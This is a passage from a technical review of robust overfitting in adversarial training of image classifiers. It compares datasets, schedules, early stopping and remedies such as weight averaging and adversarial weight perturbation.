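These limits are wide, but even the lower ones are far above the number of errors that similar networks make later in training. Li and Li's widest network, also 34 layers deep and ten times the usual width, misclassified about 215 training images after 200 epochs, a twelfth of the 2,608 that every WRN-34-10 run got wrong at its peak. Wang and colleagues' PreActResNet-18 still misclassified just under 2,700 after 1,000 epochs, about a third of the 8,360 for a ResNet-18. The comparison is rough because the runs come from different papers.

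Robust overfitting also occurs in larger networks. Rice and colleagues trained 28-layer wide residual networks of many widths, and at every width the best checkpoint had a higher robust training error than the final one. Doubling the width factor from 10 to 20 lowered the best robust test error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final one from 51.4% to 48.8%, so the gap between them shrank only from 8.2 points to 7.0.

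The table doesn't settle whether overfitting always starts at the same robust training error. A common threshold between 28% and 48% would fit all four rows, but so would four different thresholds. The schedule experiments give indirect support for a fixed level within one network. When Rice and colleagues varied the epoch of a PreActResNet-18's first learning-rate decay from 60 to 100, its best robust test error stayed between 46.7% and 47.4%. The network seems to reach about the same state before it starts to overfit, regardless of the epoch.

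### The gap on other datasets

Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting on every dataset they tried. The table shows their PGD-AT errors in per cent, and the change in error from the best checkpoint to the end of training in percentage points.

| Dataset and norm | Best robust test error | Final robust test error | Change in robust error | Change in clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 39.0 | 45.6 | +6.6 | −0.2 |
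| SVHN, ℓ2 | 25.2 | 26.4 | +1.2 | −0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 43.2 | 51.4 | +8.2 | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 28.4 | 31.1 | +2.7 | −0.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 71.9 | 78.6 | +6.7 | −1.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 56.8 | 62.5 | +5.7 | +2.4 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 62.7 | 85.5 | +22.8 | +13.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 63.0 | 94.8 | +31.8 | +23.1 |

In the first five rows, the network gets slightly better at classifying clean test images but worse at classifying perturbed ones. In the CIFAR-10 run with the ℓ∞ attack, the share of test images that the network classified correctly when clean but incorrectly under attack grew from 29.3% to 38.0%. This 8.7-point increase is larger than the rise in robust error. So the images that lose their robustness are, on balance, ones the network still classifies correctly when clean, which means the decision boundary has moved closer to them without crossing them.

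On ImageNet, by contrast, more than half of the rise in robust error comes with a rise in clean error, so these networks also get worse at classifying ordinary photographs. The clean errors are very noisy, though, with a standard deviation of 14 points for the ℓ∞ network.

TRADES also overfits. The robust test error of a WRN-28-10 trained with it until convergence rose from 45.0% to 50.6%. Rice and colleagues tried TRADES against the ℓ∞ attack with two networks and two schedules, and performance degraded in three of the four combinations. The exception was the smaller network, a PreActResNet-18, on the 100-epoch schedule, which had limited capacity and too little time to fit the data.

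### The images that the network fits last

The images still left to fit at the peak are not a random sample. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, rank training images by their learning stability, the share of epochs in which the network classifies the perturbed image correctly:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\,\big|\{\,t : f_t(x+\delta) = y\,\}\big|$$

Here $f_t$ is the network at epoch t, T is the total number of epochs, and δ is the perturbation. In a 200-epoch run, an image that the network gets right only after epoch 150 scores 0.25, while one it gets right after epoch 20 scores 0.9. An image that the network keeps learning and forgetting also scores low. The ranking is much the same across random seeds, training methods and architectures.

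Images with low scores often look ambiguous even to people. Dong and colleagues call them low-quality examples, although on inspection most aren't simply mislabelled. They split CIFAR-10 into halves of higher and lower quality, with balanced classes, and trained a PreActResNet-18 on each. The model trained on the higher-quality half showed almost no robust overfitting, while the one trained on the lower-quality half showed much more.

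They then removed images from the full training set, lowest quality first. On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting disappeared once they had removed about 30% of the images with PGD-AT, or about 50% with TRADES. Removing the same number of random images usually didn't stop it, so the smaller training set can't be the reason. Removing low-quality images also seems to do little harm. With PGD-AT, they could remove 40% of the CIFAR-10 images before the best robust accuracy against AutoAttack fell by a full percentage point, and removing only the lowest-quality images raised it.

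When networks were trained without an attack, the low-quality half of CIFAR-10 gave higher clean accuracy than the high-quality half. Late-fitted images therefore help clean training, although they harm adversarial training. Dong and colleagues conjecture that a network forgets robust features when it learns perturbed versions of these images.

Lee and Chung tested similar images more directly. They call a training image unlearnable for an architecture if the network misclassified it at peak robust accuracy in all 60 runs, ten for each of six training methods. ResNet-18 had 5,217 such images. They built CIFAR-10 training sets from images that the network classified correctly in every run, then replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. A ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT overfitted more as the share of unlearnable images grew.

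Their theory suggests that a few such images are enough. It extends Li and Li's model of images as patches of signal and noise. Most images carry a signal that survives the attack, but a few carry one that the network cannot represent. Without those few, the network learns the usable signal, its gradients shrink, and robust test error goes to zero. When they are included, a gradient remains after the network has fitted the rest, and the network goes on to memorise the noise in at least one of them. This takes a time of the same order as Li and Li's $T_1$, and robust test error ends up at about one half or higher, even on test images that carry the usable signal. The proof covers training sets in which the number of unlearnable images grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of dimensions. It also assumes that the data has far more dimensions, relative to the size of the training set,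 than CIFAR-10 has, and that the network is built so that it cannot represent the second signal.

A WRN-34-10 has 1,559 unlearnable images, less than a third of the ResNet-18's 5,217, but it doesn't appear to overfit less. In runs with AutoAttack, the label-noise paper by Dong and colleagues reported that robust accuracy fell by 6.25 points for a WRN-34-10 and 5.93 for a PreActResNet-18. The larger network probably memorises its remaining images more completely, in which case the number of hard images doesn't predict how much they will reduce robust accuracy.

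### When the label no longer suits the image

Images that are fitted late might do harm because their labels don't suit them. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* attributes the harm to one-hot labels, which give one class a probability of 100% and every other class zero. To memorise such a label, a network has to be certain of the class even when the image is ambiguous.

In the label-noise paper, it is the attack that makes the labels partly wrong. Suppose that a perturbed picture of a dog has only a 90% chance of being a dog, judged by its contents. If every picture like it keeps the label "dog", about 10% of those labels are wrong. Dong and colleagues prove a lower limit on this share:

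$$p_e \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M \;-\; \text{sampling error}$$

Here q is the average probability of the assigned label on clean images, a measure of data quality. L caps how steeply the true label probability can change, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are that probability's smallest and largest curvature near an image. When every clean image is unambiguous, q is 1 and the first term disappears. The limit grows with the radius when the radius is small, but at a large radius the squared term dominates and the theorem guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that the true probability curves in every direction around each image, which is hard to check for photographs.

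The label-noise account's predictions are better supported than its assumptions. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, robust overfitting became milder with a smaller perturbation radius or higher-quality images, and clean training on the same kind of subset showed none. Wang and colleagues object that explanations borrowed from clean training can't account for why clean training itself hardly overfits. The label-noise account answers this objection because it holds that clean images keep labels that suit them.

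The decline in robust overfitting at radii above about 10/255 is harder to explain, because a stronger attack should make more labels wrong. The explanation also has to include slow fitting. Wrong labels do damage only once the network memorises them, and at a large radius a normal run ends before that happens.

Lee and Chung's experiments with adversarial distillation show what happens when the labels are softer. In this method, a student network learns to match a robust teacher's probabilities on perturbed images, instead of one-hot labels. They compared two teachers, using five versions of the method with each:

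| Average over five methods | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Student's fall in robust test accuracy from its peak | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |
| Student's final accuracy under PGD, 20 steps | 42.46% | 54.97% |
| Student's final clean accuracy | 84.33% | 85.10% |

Entropy measures how evenly the teacher spreads its probability across classes, and with ten classes it can't exceed 2.30. The confident teacher gives almost one-hot labels. Its students reached about 96% robust training accuracy, while the uncertain teacher's students reached about 83%. These figures are calculated by adding the reported gap between training and test accuracy to the test accuracy. The uncertain teacher's students left about a sixth of the training set unfitted and kept nearly all their robustness.

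As in Rice and colleagues' runs, overfitting reduced robustness but barely affected clean accuracy, which differs by less than a point between the two groups. The two teachers also differ in architecture and training history, and the uncertain one may be less confident about easy images too. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the labels on unlearnable images, though the experiment that varied the share of those images supports the same explanation.

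### Small losses or large ones

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, seem to attribute robust overfitting to the opposite kind of image. They trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at radii up to 10/255 and looked at the loss on each training image. Most losses were small at small radii, where the network didn't overfit, but at larger radii, where it did, there were many large losses as well as many small ones.

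Yu and colleagues then tested the effect of removing each group from training at radius 8/255. Removing images with large losses, starting at epoch 100 just before overfitting would begin, made little difference. Removing images with small losses, beginning at the start of training, stopped the overfitting. They conclude that small-loss images cause the overfitting, whereas they read *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* as attributing it to large-loss images.

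Some of this disagreement is about when the loss is measured. Yu and colleagues also separated images whose loss was already small before the learning-rate decay from those whose loss became small afterwards, and the second group did most of the harm. The network fits these images late, so they count as large-loss images at epoch 99 and as small-loss images at epoch 130. Lin's account of sudden high confidence is consistent with this, since under cross-entropy high confidence in the correct label means a small loss.

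But timing doesn't fully resolve the conflict. Dong and colleagues stopped overfitting by removing low-quality images, and most of those images should be among the ones with large losses at epoch 100. It is still unclear why removing large-loss images failed.

Removing small-loss images may work because it keeps the network from completely fitting any image. Yu and colleagues' general algorithm checks the current loss of each image in each batch, and its removal version sets the loss to zero for any image below a threshold. With a threshold of 1, for example, an image would stop contributing as soon as the network gave its label a probability above 37%. This is more like early stopping for each image than like deleting a harmful group, so its success doesn't show that small-loss images are harmful in themselves.

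If the large-loss filter also used the current loss, an ambiguous image could return to training whenever its loss fell below the cut-off, and the network could then memorise it. Dong and colleagues instead removed their chosen images permanently before training. Permanently deleting the images with the largest losses at epoch 100 could settle whether low-quality images do the harm. If they do, overfitting should shrink.

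Dong and colleagues' experiment is the stronger evidence about which images matter, because it included a control that removed images at random. Yu and colleagues add that the damage happens while the network reduces losses that were still large at the learning rate decay.

### A second fall in test error

Robust test error may eventually stop rising. The label-noise paper argues that robust overfitting is the early part of an epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises, and falls again much later in training. Clean training often shows this pattern only when a large share of the labels are wrong, but in adversarial training the perturbations would cause the wrong labels.

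Dong and colleagues' main evidence is a WRN-28-5 whose robust test error began to fall again after 1,000 epochs, or about 391,000 weight updates. They trained it with PGD-10 at radius 8/255, a constant learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay. They plot the error without giving values, and they claim only that it falls again, not that it drops below its first minimum.

A PreActResNet-18 and a VGG-11, a convolutional network without residual connections, followed similar curves, though the second fall came later for the VGG-11. The learning-rate schedule mattered more. In runs of 1,000 epochs, the second fall appeared with a cosine schedule and with a cyclic schedule that raised the rate to 0.2 over 400 epochs and then lowered it to zero. It did not appear with a piecewise schedule that cut the rate at epochs 100 and 500. Dong and colleagues suggest that the very low rate late in that run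 may have delayed the second fall.

Slow fitting could explain the long wait for a second fall in test error. In double descent, test error tends to peak around the point where a model can just fit its training set, including the wrong labels, and to fall beyond it. If the same pattern holds as the number of epochs grows, the second fall can't begin until the network has nearly finished fitting. Suppose that test error peaked at epoch 100 in a run on clean inputs with some wrong labels, and that adversarial examples took ten times as long to fit. The peak would then move to about epoch 1,000, five times the length of a standard run.

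Wang and colleagues trained a network for a thousand epochs with learning-rate decay and report no recovery in robust test accuracy. However, the network's robust training error was still above 5% at the end, so by the argument above it hadn't yet reached the point where a second fall would start. The run is consistent with Dong and colleagues' piecewise result, but it neither confirms nor rules out the double descent claim.

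A wide network would be a better test, because it can get below 1% robust training error within 200 epochs. At the end of a 200-epoch run, the robust test error of networks that size is still far above its best value, so it doesn't start its second fall as soon as training error gets close to zero. None of these studies reports training one for another thousand epochs on the same schedule.

Rice and colleagues' width experiments also make the argument less certain. They found double descent there too, with the final robust test error falling, rising, and falling again as width increased. The second fall began at a width factor of 5, well before the networks could fit the whole perturbed training set, so it may not require near-zero training error. Rice and colleagues concluded that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena, but Dong and colleagues' long runs suggest that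 longer training, like greater width, might eventually help, though only after a great deal of computation.

The PreActResNet-18 result is also relevant to whether overfitting requires learning-rate decay. At a constant rate of 0.1, Wang and colleagues' PreActResNet-18 showed no robust overfitting in 1,000 epochs, but Dong and colleagues' PreActResNet-18 did overfit. The difference can't be due to network size, but it might be due to weight decay, which only Wang and colleagues used. At a high learning rate, weight decay could stop a network from memorising the hardest images.

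### What slow fitting predicts about onset

If the most harmful images are among the last a network fits, robust test error should start rising well before robust training error approaches zero. A run should also show little overfitting if it ends before the network memorises those images, or if the attack is too strong for the network to memorise them. The short TRADES run and the decline in overfitting above 10/255 are consistent with this.

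The epoch at which robust overfitting begins depends heavily on the learning rate, and slow fitting doesn't predict it. A training error of 5% would come too late as a warning, since a ResNet-18 passes its best checkpoint while that error is still at least 15%.

Slow fitting also cannot explain why memorising the last images to be fitted is harmful, because clean-trained networks memorise the same images and benefit from doing so. Nor is slow fitting necessary for overfitting, since Zhu and Rao's pretrained BERT models fitted their training data within a few epochs and still overfitted.

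## Choosing a stopping point and a learning-rate schedule

Training error keeps falling during robust overfitting, so anyone who wants the most robust checkpoint has to look for it on images outside the training set. The usual procedure is early stopping with a validation set:

1. Before training, set aside some of the training images as a validation set. The network never trains on them.
2. After each epoch, attack the validation images with PGD, using the current weights, and record the robust error.
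3. Save the weights whenever this error reaches a new low.
4. At the end, go back to the last saved weights and measure their robust error once on the test set.

One can apply early stopping after training ends by running the whole schedule and then picking the best checkpoint. This uses more compute than halting partway but avoids stopping too soon.

### How well a small validation set works

Rice and colleagues tested this procedure with a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, holding out 1,000 of the 50,000 training images. The checkpoint with the lowest validation error had a robust test error of 46.9%. The checkpoint that did best on the test set had 46.7%, a difference of about 20 of the 10,000 test images. The validation curve followed the test curve closely throughout the run.

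Choosing the checkpoint on the test set makes the reported error too low. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true robust error of 47%. With 10,000 test images, each measured error would typically be off by about half a point. If these deviations were independent, the lowest of the 20 would be about 0.9 points below the true error. Real checkpoints from one run misclassify many of the same images, which reduces the bias and may explain why Rice and colleagues found such a small gap. But even a few tenths of a point can matter when two methods differ by less than a point.

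A validation set of 1,000 images is noisier, with a typical deviation of about 1.6 points. It is precise enough to detect a rise of eight points, but not to rank neighbouring checkpoints reliably.

Early stopping usually lowers clean accuracy slightly, because clean error often keeps falling during robust overfitting. For the WRN-28-10, it lowered clean accuracy by half a point with PGD-AT and 0.9 points with TRADES, but raised robust accuracy by several points.

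The validation attack should be reasonably strong, because a weaker one can overstate robustness. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, used 40-step PGD on 1,024 validation images. They trained one network with MART, whose loss treats misclassified images differently, and its accuracy was 71.08% against 20-step PGD but only 60.63% against a stronger combination of attacks.

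*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar problem with a method that cuts some training attacks short. In one ResNet-18 run, the method lowered accuracy under PGD-10 only from 53.58% to 53.22%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.51% to 46.04%.

The validation metric used to choose a checkpoint can also matter. *Don't stop me now* (2026), a study of ordinary training, compares choosing checkpoints by validation loss with choosing them by a target metric such as accuracy. It notes that the training loss may not match the metric people care about. Rice and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues both choose checkpoints by the share of validation images on which the attack fools the network.

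### Smoother schedules also overfit

If the sudden drop in the learning rate sets off robust overfitting, a gentler schedule might prevent it. Rice and colleagues compared five schedules on a PreActResNet-18. The last column of the table counts the epochs at a learning rate of 0.05 or below, which was low enough for this network to overfit on CIFAR-10. The count excludes the cyclic schedule's initial rise.

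| Schedule | Learning rate | Epochs at 0.05 or below |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise | 0.1, then 0.01 from epoch 100 and 0.001 from epoch 150 | 100 of 200 |
| Multiple decay | 0.1, lowered by 0.01 every 50 epochs | 250 of 500 |
| Linear | 0.1 until epoch 100, falling steadily to 0.01 by epoch 150, then constant | 72 of 200 |
| Cosine | Falls from 0.1 to 0 along a cosine curve | 100 of 200 |
| Cyclic | Rises from 0 to 0.2 by epoch 80, then falls steadily to 0 | 30 of 200 |

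The smoother schedules gave smoother curves, but robust test error still rose after its low point. Each one's best checkpoint was also worse than the piecewise schedule's.

The last column suggests why smoothing didn't help. Every schedule eventually reaches a learning rate at which the network can memorise perturbed images, and training then continues for dozens of epochs. The cyclic schedule leaves the least time for this, and its best checkpoint came near the end of the run. Stretching the cycle to 300 epochs made both the best and the final checkpoint worse.

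A sudden drop in the learning rate may give a better best checkpoint than a gradual decline because it reduces noise in the weights and lowers the error immediately, while memorisation takes longer. With a gradual decline, memorisation has already done some damage by the time the rate is low enough for the full benefit. This explanation fits the curves, though nobody seems to have tested it directly.

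Gowal and colleagues found a larger difference between schedules with a WRN-28-10, even though they used early stopping every time. Accuracy under AutoAttack combined with another strong attack was 50.80% with the piecewise schedule, 47.49% with a cosine schedule and 47.73% with an exponential one. Their exponential schedule lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 over the run, reaching 0.05 after only about 30 epochs.

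They don't rule out that better tuning would close this gap, and they note that smoother schedules are less sensitive to the exact stopping point. With a much larger network, extra data and weight averaging, the cosine schedule was better by 0.24 points. So the piecewise schedule is a good default for a standard CIFAR-10 run, but it isn't always the best.

### Tuning the piecewise schedule

Rice and colleagues then varied one setting of the piecewise schedule at a time. The table gives the best robust test error in each run. The default learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops to 0.01 at epoch 100.

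| Setting varied | Values tried, with the best robust test error |
|---|---|
| Epoch of the drop | 60: 47.4%; 70: 47.3%; 80: 46.9%; 90: 47.3%; 100: 46.7% |
| Starting rate | 0.06: 47.4%; 0.08: 46.7%; 0.1: 46.7%; 0.3: 48.7%; 0.5: 51.0% |
| Rate after the drop | 0.006: 46.0%; 0.008: 46.1%; 0.01: 46.7%; 0.03: 47.8%; 0.05: 49.3% |

The timing of the learning-rate drop has little effect on the best error. Dropping the rate at epoch 60 instead of 100 raises that error by 0.7 points but saves 40 epochs, which could be worthwhile when compute is limited. The error doesn't change steadily as the drop moves from epoch 60 to 100, so differences of a few tenths of a point are probably noise. The best errors are also selected on the test set, which makes them slightly optimistic.

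The learning rate after the drop has a clearer effect, since the error falls with each reduction from 0.05 to 0.006. The error might fall a little further at lower rates, which Rice and colleagues didn't try. But Wang and colleagues found that larger drops also increase robust overfitting, so saving the best checkpoint matters more when the rate drops further.

Warming up the learning rate makes almost no difference to PGD-AT. Pang and colleagues raised it from zero over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs, and a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 0.1 to 0.4 points.

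They also tried lowering the learning rate unusually early. When they trained a WRN-34-10 with three strengths of weight decay, the network learned faster with the two weaker ones (1 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁴) but also overfitted sooner. They reran those two with learning-rate drops at epochs 40 and 45 instead of 100 and 105, just before overfitting would have begun. The resulting networks matched the clean accuracy of one trained with the usual weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, but they were still less robust.

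The original runs with weak weight decay apparently began to overfit soon after epoch 40, when the learning rate was still 0.1, so overfitting may not require a drop in the rate. This supports the earlier suggestion that strong enough weight decay can prevent overfitting at a high learning rate.

### Runs that end near the peak

Some training recipes avoid most robust overfitting by being short. The TRADES paper describes 100 epochs, but its published code lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops after epoch 76. When Rice and colleagues ran all 100 epochs, the best checkpoint was the one just after the first learning-rate drop.

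This hidden early stopping made TRADES look better relative to PGD-AT than it was. The TRADES paper reported a robust test error of 43.4%, far below the published result for PGD-AT, which was trained without early stopping. With early stopping, Rice and colleagues reduced PGD-AT's error to 42.3% against the same kind of 20-step attack.

Early stopping doesn't explain all the differences in results, however. Gowal and colleagues used it for both methods, with a stronger final attack, and TRADES again had higher robust accuracy, at 51.91% to 50.80%. Pang and colleagues report that even without early stopping, Rice and colleagues got better results from PGD-AT than the original paper did. They attribute such differences to details like weight decay.

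Single-step training can also end near its best robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues trained against FGSM for 50 epochs with a cyclic learning rate that reached 0.2. The final network had a robust test error of 53.22%, compared with 53.7% for the best checkpoint of their 200-epoch run with a piecewise schedule. If the 50-epoch cycle had the same shape as the 200-epoch one, the learning rate was at or below 0.05 for only the last seven or eight epochs. The number of epochs still needs tuning, since too few made the final network worse and too many made it overfit.

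Long single-step runs also risk catastrophic overfitting. Lin trained a PreActResNet-18 with randomly started FGSM on the standard 200-epoch schedule, and the model ended with 91.21% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy.

A cyclic schedule isn't necessarily the best choice for single-step training, though. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports 25 runs with different random seeds, each using a piecewise schedule of up to 100 epochs and ending when catastrophic overfitting began. Some of the runs that ended early still consistently beat the cyclic schedule. The stopping rule for single-step training has to catch a sudden collapse rather than a slow decline. Checking once per epoch may be too late to save the latest weights, so earlier checkpoints are essential.

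A different schedule can also save time when the attack already takes little compute. *AccelAT* (2022) tested linear, exponential, one-cycle and warm-restart schedules with free adversarial training, which reuses each backward pass. These schedules roughly halved the training time of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with similar accuracy.

### Longer runs can lower the peak

Saving the best checkpoint protects against the decline after the peak, but a longer schedule can make the peak itself worse. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for 50 to 400 epochs without extra data. They stretched the schedule to fit, so that the learning rate always dropped halfway and again three-quarters of the way through. These are the accuracies at the best checkpoint:

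| Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78.83% | 47.25% |
| 100 | 84.30% | 49.89% |
| 200 | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| 400 | 83.11% | 50.16% |

Training for 400 epochs instead of 200 doubled the compute and lowered robust accuracy by 0.64 points. The 200-epoch figure is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.23, so the drop is probably real, although the 400-epoch figure is the better of only two runs.

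The step from 100 to 200 epochs gained just 0.91 points, so a 100-epoch run is a sensible choice for early experiments. At 50 epochs, both accuracies were clearly lower, and no choice of checkpoint can fix that. (The best length was greater with extra data.)

### Ten epochs of fine-tuning

Another way to limit the time for memorisation is to start from a network already trained on clean images. Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, fine-tune such a network on PGD examples for ten epochs. The learning rate starts low so that the network retains what it learned from clean images. It rises smoothly over the first few epochs and then falls very quickly, before the network has much time to overfit.

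They chose this shape after fine-tuning the same pretrained PreActResNet-18 with six schedules, each of which halved the learning rate after a fixed number of epochs. Longer plateaus between the drops gave higher robust accuracy on training images but lower clean and robust accuracy on test images. Longer plateaus keep the rate higher for longer, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of the plateaus from that of more training overall.

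On CIFAR-10, a fine-tuned WRN-28-10 had 88.15% clean accuracy and 51.7% accuracy against 20-step PGD after 486 minutes. The paper's comparison figures for PGD-AT are 87.25% and 45.84%, after 5,418 minutes. The 486 minutes seem to cover only the fine-tuning, and clean training of a similar network takes about 750 more. Even with that added, the total is less than a quarter of the PGD-AT time.

Fine-tuning compares less well with a network trained using early stopping. The 45.84% is the original result from Mądry and colleagues, who kept the final network. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped WRN-28-10 had 57.7% accuracy against a 20-step attack, six points above the fine-tuned network, though its clean accuracy was about two points lower. Fine-tuning therefore looks like a way to get moderate robustness with little compute, not a replacement for a full run.

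Results on ImageNet at a radius of 2/255 support this reading. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took 32 hours, compared with about 280 for PGD-AT. Clean accuracy was 1.5 points higher and robust accuracy was 2 points lower.

### Schedules in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed comparisons of schedules date from 2020, and recent work appears to build on them more often than repeat them. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) still follows Gowal and colleagues in starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten halfway and three-quarters of the way through training. When it fine-tunes networks to resist new attacks, it keeps the rate at 0.001. It tests the network against the training attacks after every epoch, and when it trains on the average over several attacks, it keeps the model with the best average.

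*Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) gives a more recent test of whether the schedule causes overfitting, in models that match images with text. Adversarial prompt tuning trains only a short prompt on some classes, and the model's robustness is then tested on new ones. A gap in robust loss between the training classes and the new ones appeared at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.004 and at training lengths from 50 to 200 epochs, though its size varied. This kind of overfitting differs from a rise in error on the same classes, but it also persists under ordinary changes to the schedule.

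### Planning a CIFAR-10 run

Suppose someone is training a PreActResNet-18 with PGD-10 at radius 8/255 and weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. They set aside 1,000 training images, which leaves 49,000, or 383 updates per epoch. They use a learning rate of 0.1 until epoch 100 and 0.01 until epoch 150. They skip the final 50 epochs at 0.001 because most of the robust overfitting happens soon after the first learning-rate drop.

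At 59.1 seconds per epoch, the RTX 4090 timing given earlier, training takes about 2 hours 28 minutes. Attacking the validation images with ten PGD steps after every epoch adds roughly 2%, or three minutes. Using 40 steps adds about 11 minutes, which is still a small increase for a more reliable choice of checkpoint. If the run resembles the one by Rice and colleagues, validation error will drop sharply after epoch 100, reach a low near 47%, where the saved checkpoint comes from, and then climb.

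It would be simpler to stop at, say, epoch 105 every time and skip the validation set. That might work well for this exact run, but the best stopping point moves a great deal between setups:

| Run | Best checkpoint or start of overfitting |
|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues, SVHN, ℓ2 attack | Error rises after epoch 9 |
| Pang and colleagues, WRN-34-10, weak weight decay | Overfits soon after epoch 40 |
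| Rice and colleagues, WRN-28-10, drops at 100 and 150 | Best shortly after epoch 100 |
| Gowal and colleagues, WRN-28-10, drops at 100 and 150 | Best shortly after epoch 150 |
| Rice and colleagues, PreActResNet-18, cyclic schedule | Best near epoch 200 |

The two WRN-28-10 runs are the hardest to reconcile with a fixed stopping rule, because their best checkpoints come about 50 epochs apart even though they share a dataset, batch size, weight decay and schedule. Small differences in the training code or the validation attack may explain the gap. The radius also matters. At 2/255, where *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* found only mild overfitting, stopping at epoch 105 might end training too early.

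An automatic rule that stops after 20 epochs without improvement can end training too early. Validation error can stay level for that long while the learning rate is still 0.1, before the learning-rate drop that brings the largest gain. It's safer to start counting only after the last planned drop. In the example, counting would start after epoch 100, so a run whose validation error is lowest at epoch 105 would end at epoch 125, saving about 25 minutes.

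Stopping at a target robust training error doesn't require a validation set either, but the right target is hard to know. An 18-layer network reaches 5% error far too late, while a much looser target could stop the run before the learning rate drops. Lee and Chung's ranges for the training error at the peak are too wide to give one safe target for every network.

A low training error can also mislead early in a run, as it did for Zhu and Rao's BERT models, or after catastrophic overfitting. More generally, *Don't stop me now* warns that stopping rules based only on training data can bias the choice of model and inflate estimates of its performance.

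## Training longer without robust overfitting

If the images that a network fits late cause robust overfitting, slowing or blocking that fitting should delay or prevent the overfitting. Researchers have proposed many remedies that might do this, most of them between 2020 and 2023, and their results can serve as tests of this idea.

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT and the standard 200-epoch piecewise schedule. Robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, when robust training accuracy was about 60%. By epoch 200, robust training accuracy had risen to 84% and robust test accuracy had fallen to about 43%. A remedy that works by blocking this late fitting should therefore leave robust training accuracy closer to 60% than to 84%.

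### Weight averaging doesn't slow fitting

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network. After each update, the copy's weights φ move slightly towards the weights θ that the optimiser is training:

$$\varphi \leftarrow \gamma\,\varphi + (1-\gamma)\,\theta$$

With γ = 0.999, the average mostly reflects the last thousand updates, or about two and a half epochs. Testing uses only the averaged copy, and θ trains as it would without averaging. Plain weight averaging therefore can't slow fitting, which makes it a good control.

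In 2023 experiments by Wang and colleagues, weight averaging raised a PreActResNet-18's best accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.51% to 49.89%. Accuracy still fell to 43.83% by epoch 200, a drop of 6.1 points compared with 5.2 for ordinary PGD-AT. Averaging probably removes some noise from the weights, but the average gets worse when the weights do. The noise reduction also shows up early in training, when Gowal and colleagues saw averaged networks quickly reach about 50% robust accuracy.

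Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, proposed that averaging works better when something else reduces robust overfitting. CutMix, an augmentation that replaces part of one training image with part of another, may do this. With averaging and CutMix together, Wang and colleagues' network had 49.67% accuracy at its best checkpoint and 49.59% at the end. Accuracy barely declined, but its peak was no higher than with averaging alone.

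### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu, Xia and Wang's own remedy, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), attacks the weights as well as the images. With ρ(w) as the average loss on perturbed training images, the objective is

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\;\rho(w+v)$$

Here $w_l$ is the weights of layer l, $v_l$ is their perturbation, and γ limits its relative size, usually to between 0.1% and 1%. (This γ has nothing to do with the one in weight averaging.) One update goes like this:

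1. Perturb the batch of images with PGD-10 as usual.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch loss with respect to the weights, and take one step uphill in each layer, within the limit. This gives v.
3. Compute the gradient again at w + v and take the optimiser step.
4. Subtract v.

The update is w ← w − η∇ρ(w + v), which changes the current weights w using the gradient at w + v, a nearby point with higher loss. This adds only about 8% to the training time. A set of weights now has a low loss only if nearby weights do too, which rules out the narrow valleys in the loss that seem to appear after the learning-rate decay.

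AWP raised final CIFAR-10 accuracy against 20-step PGD from 44.44% to 54.73%. With a weight perturbation half as large, it raised the best checkpoint's accuracy from 52.79% to 55.39%. In Wu, Xia and Wang's plots for several values of γ, the gap between robust training and test accuracy shrank as γ grew, but both accuracies fell at γ = 0.02.

Making the training set harder to fit isn't enough by itself. Perturbing the weights in random directions instead hardly improved test accuracy for γ up to 0.3. From about 0.6, accuracy got worse because the network could no longer learn the training images well.

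### Softened labels and ReBAT

A softened label gives some probability to the other classes. Label smoothing is the simplest version. For K classes it replaces the one-hot label y with

$$\tilde{y} = (1-s)\,y + \frac{s}{K}$$

With ten classes and s = 0.1, the target probability is 91% for the correct class and 1% for each of the others. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the network is 91% confident, so becoming more certain than that about an ambiguous image doesn't reduce the loss.

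Label smoothing softens every image's label equally, but a second model can provide softer labels for the images that need them. ReBAT, from Wang and colleagues, uses the weight-averaged copy as that second model. For a perturbed image x with label y, the loss is

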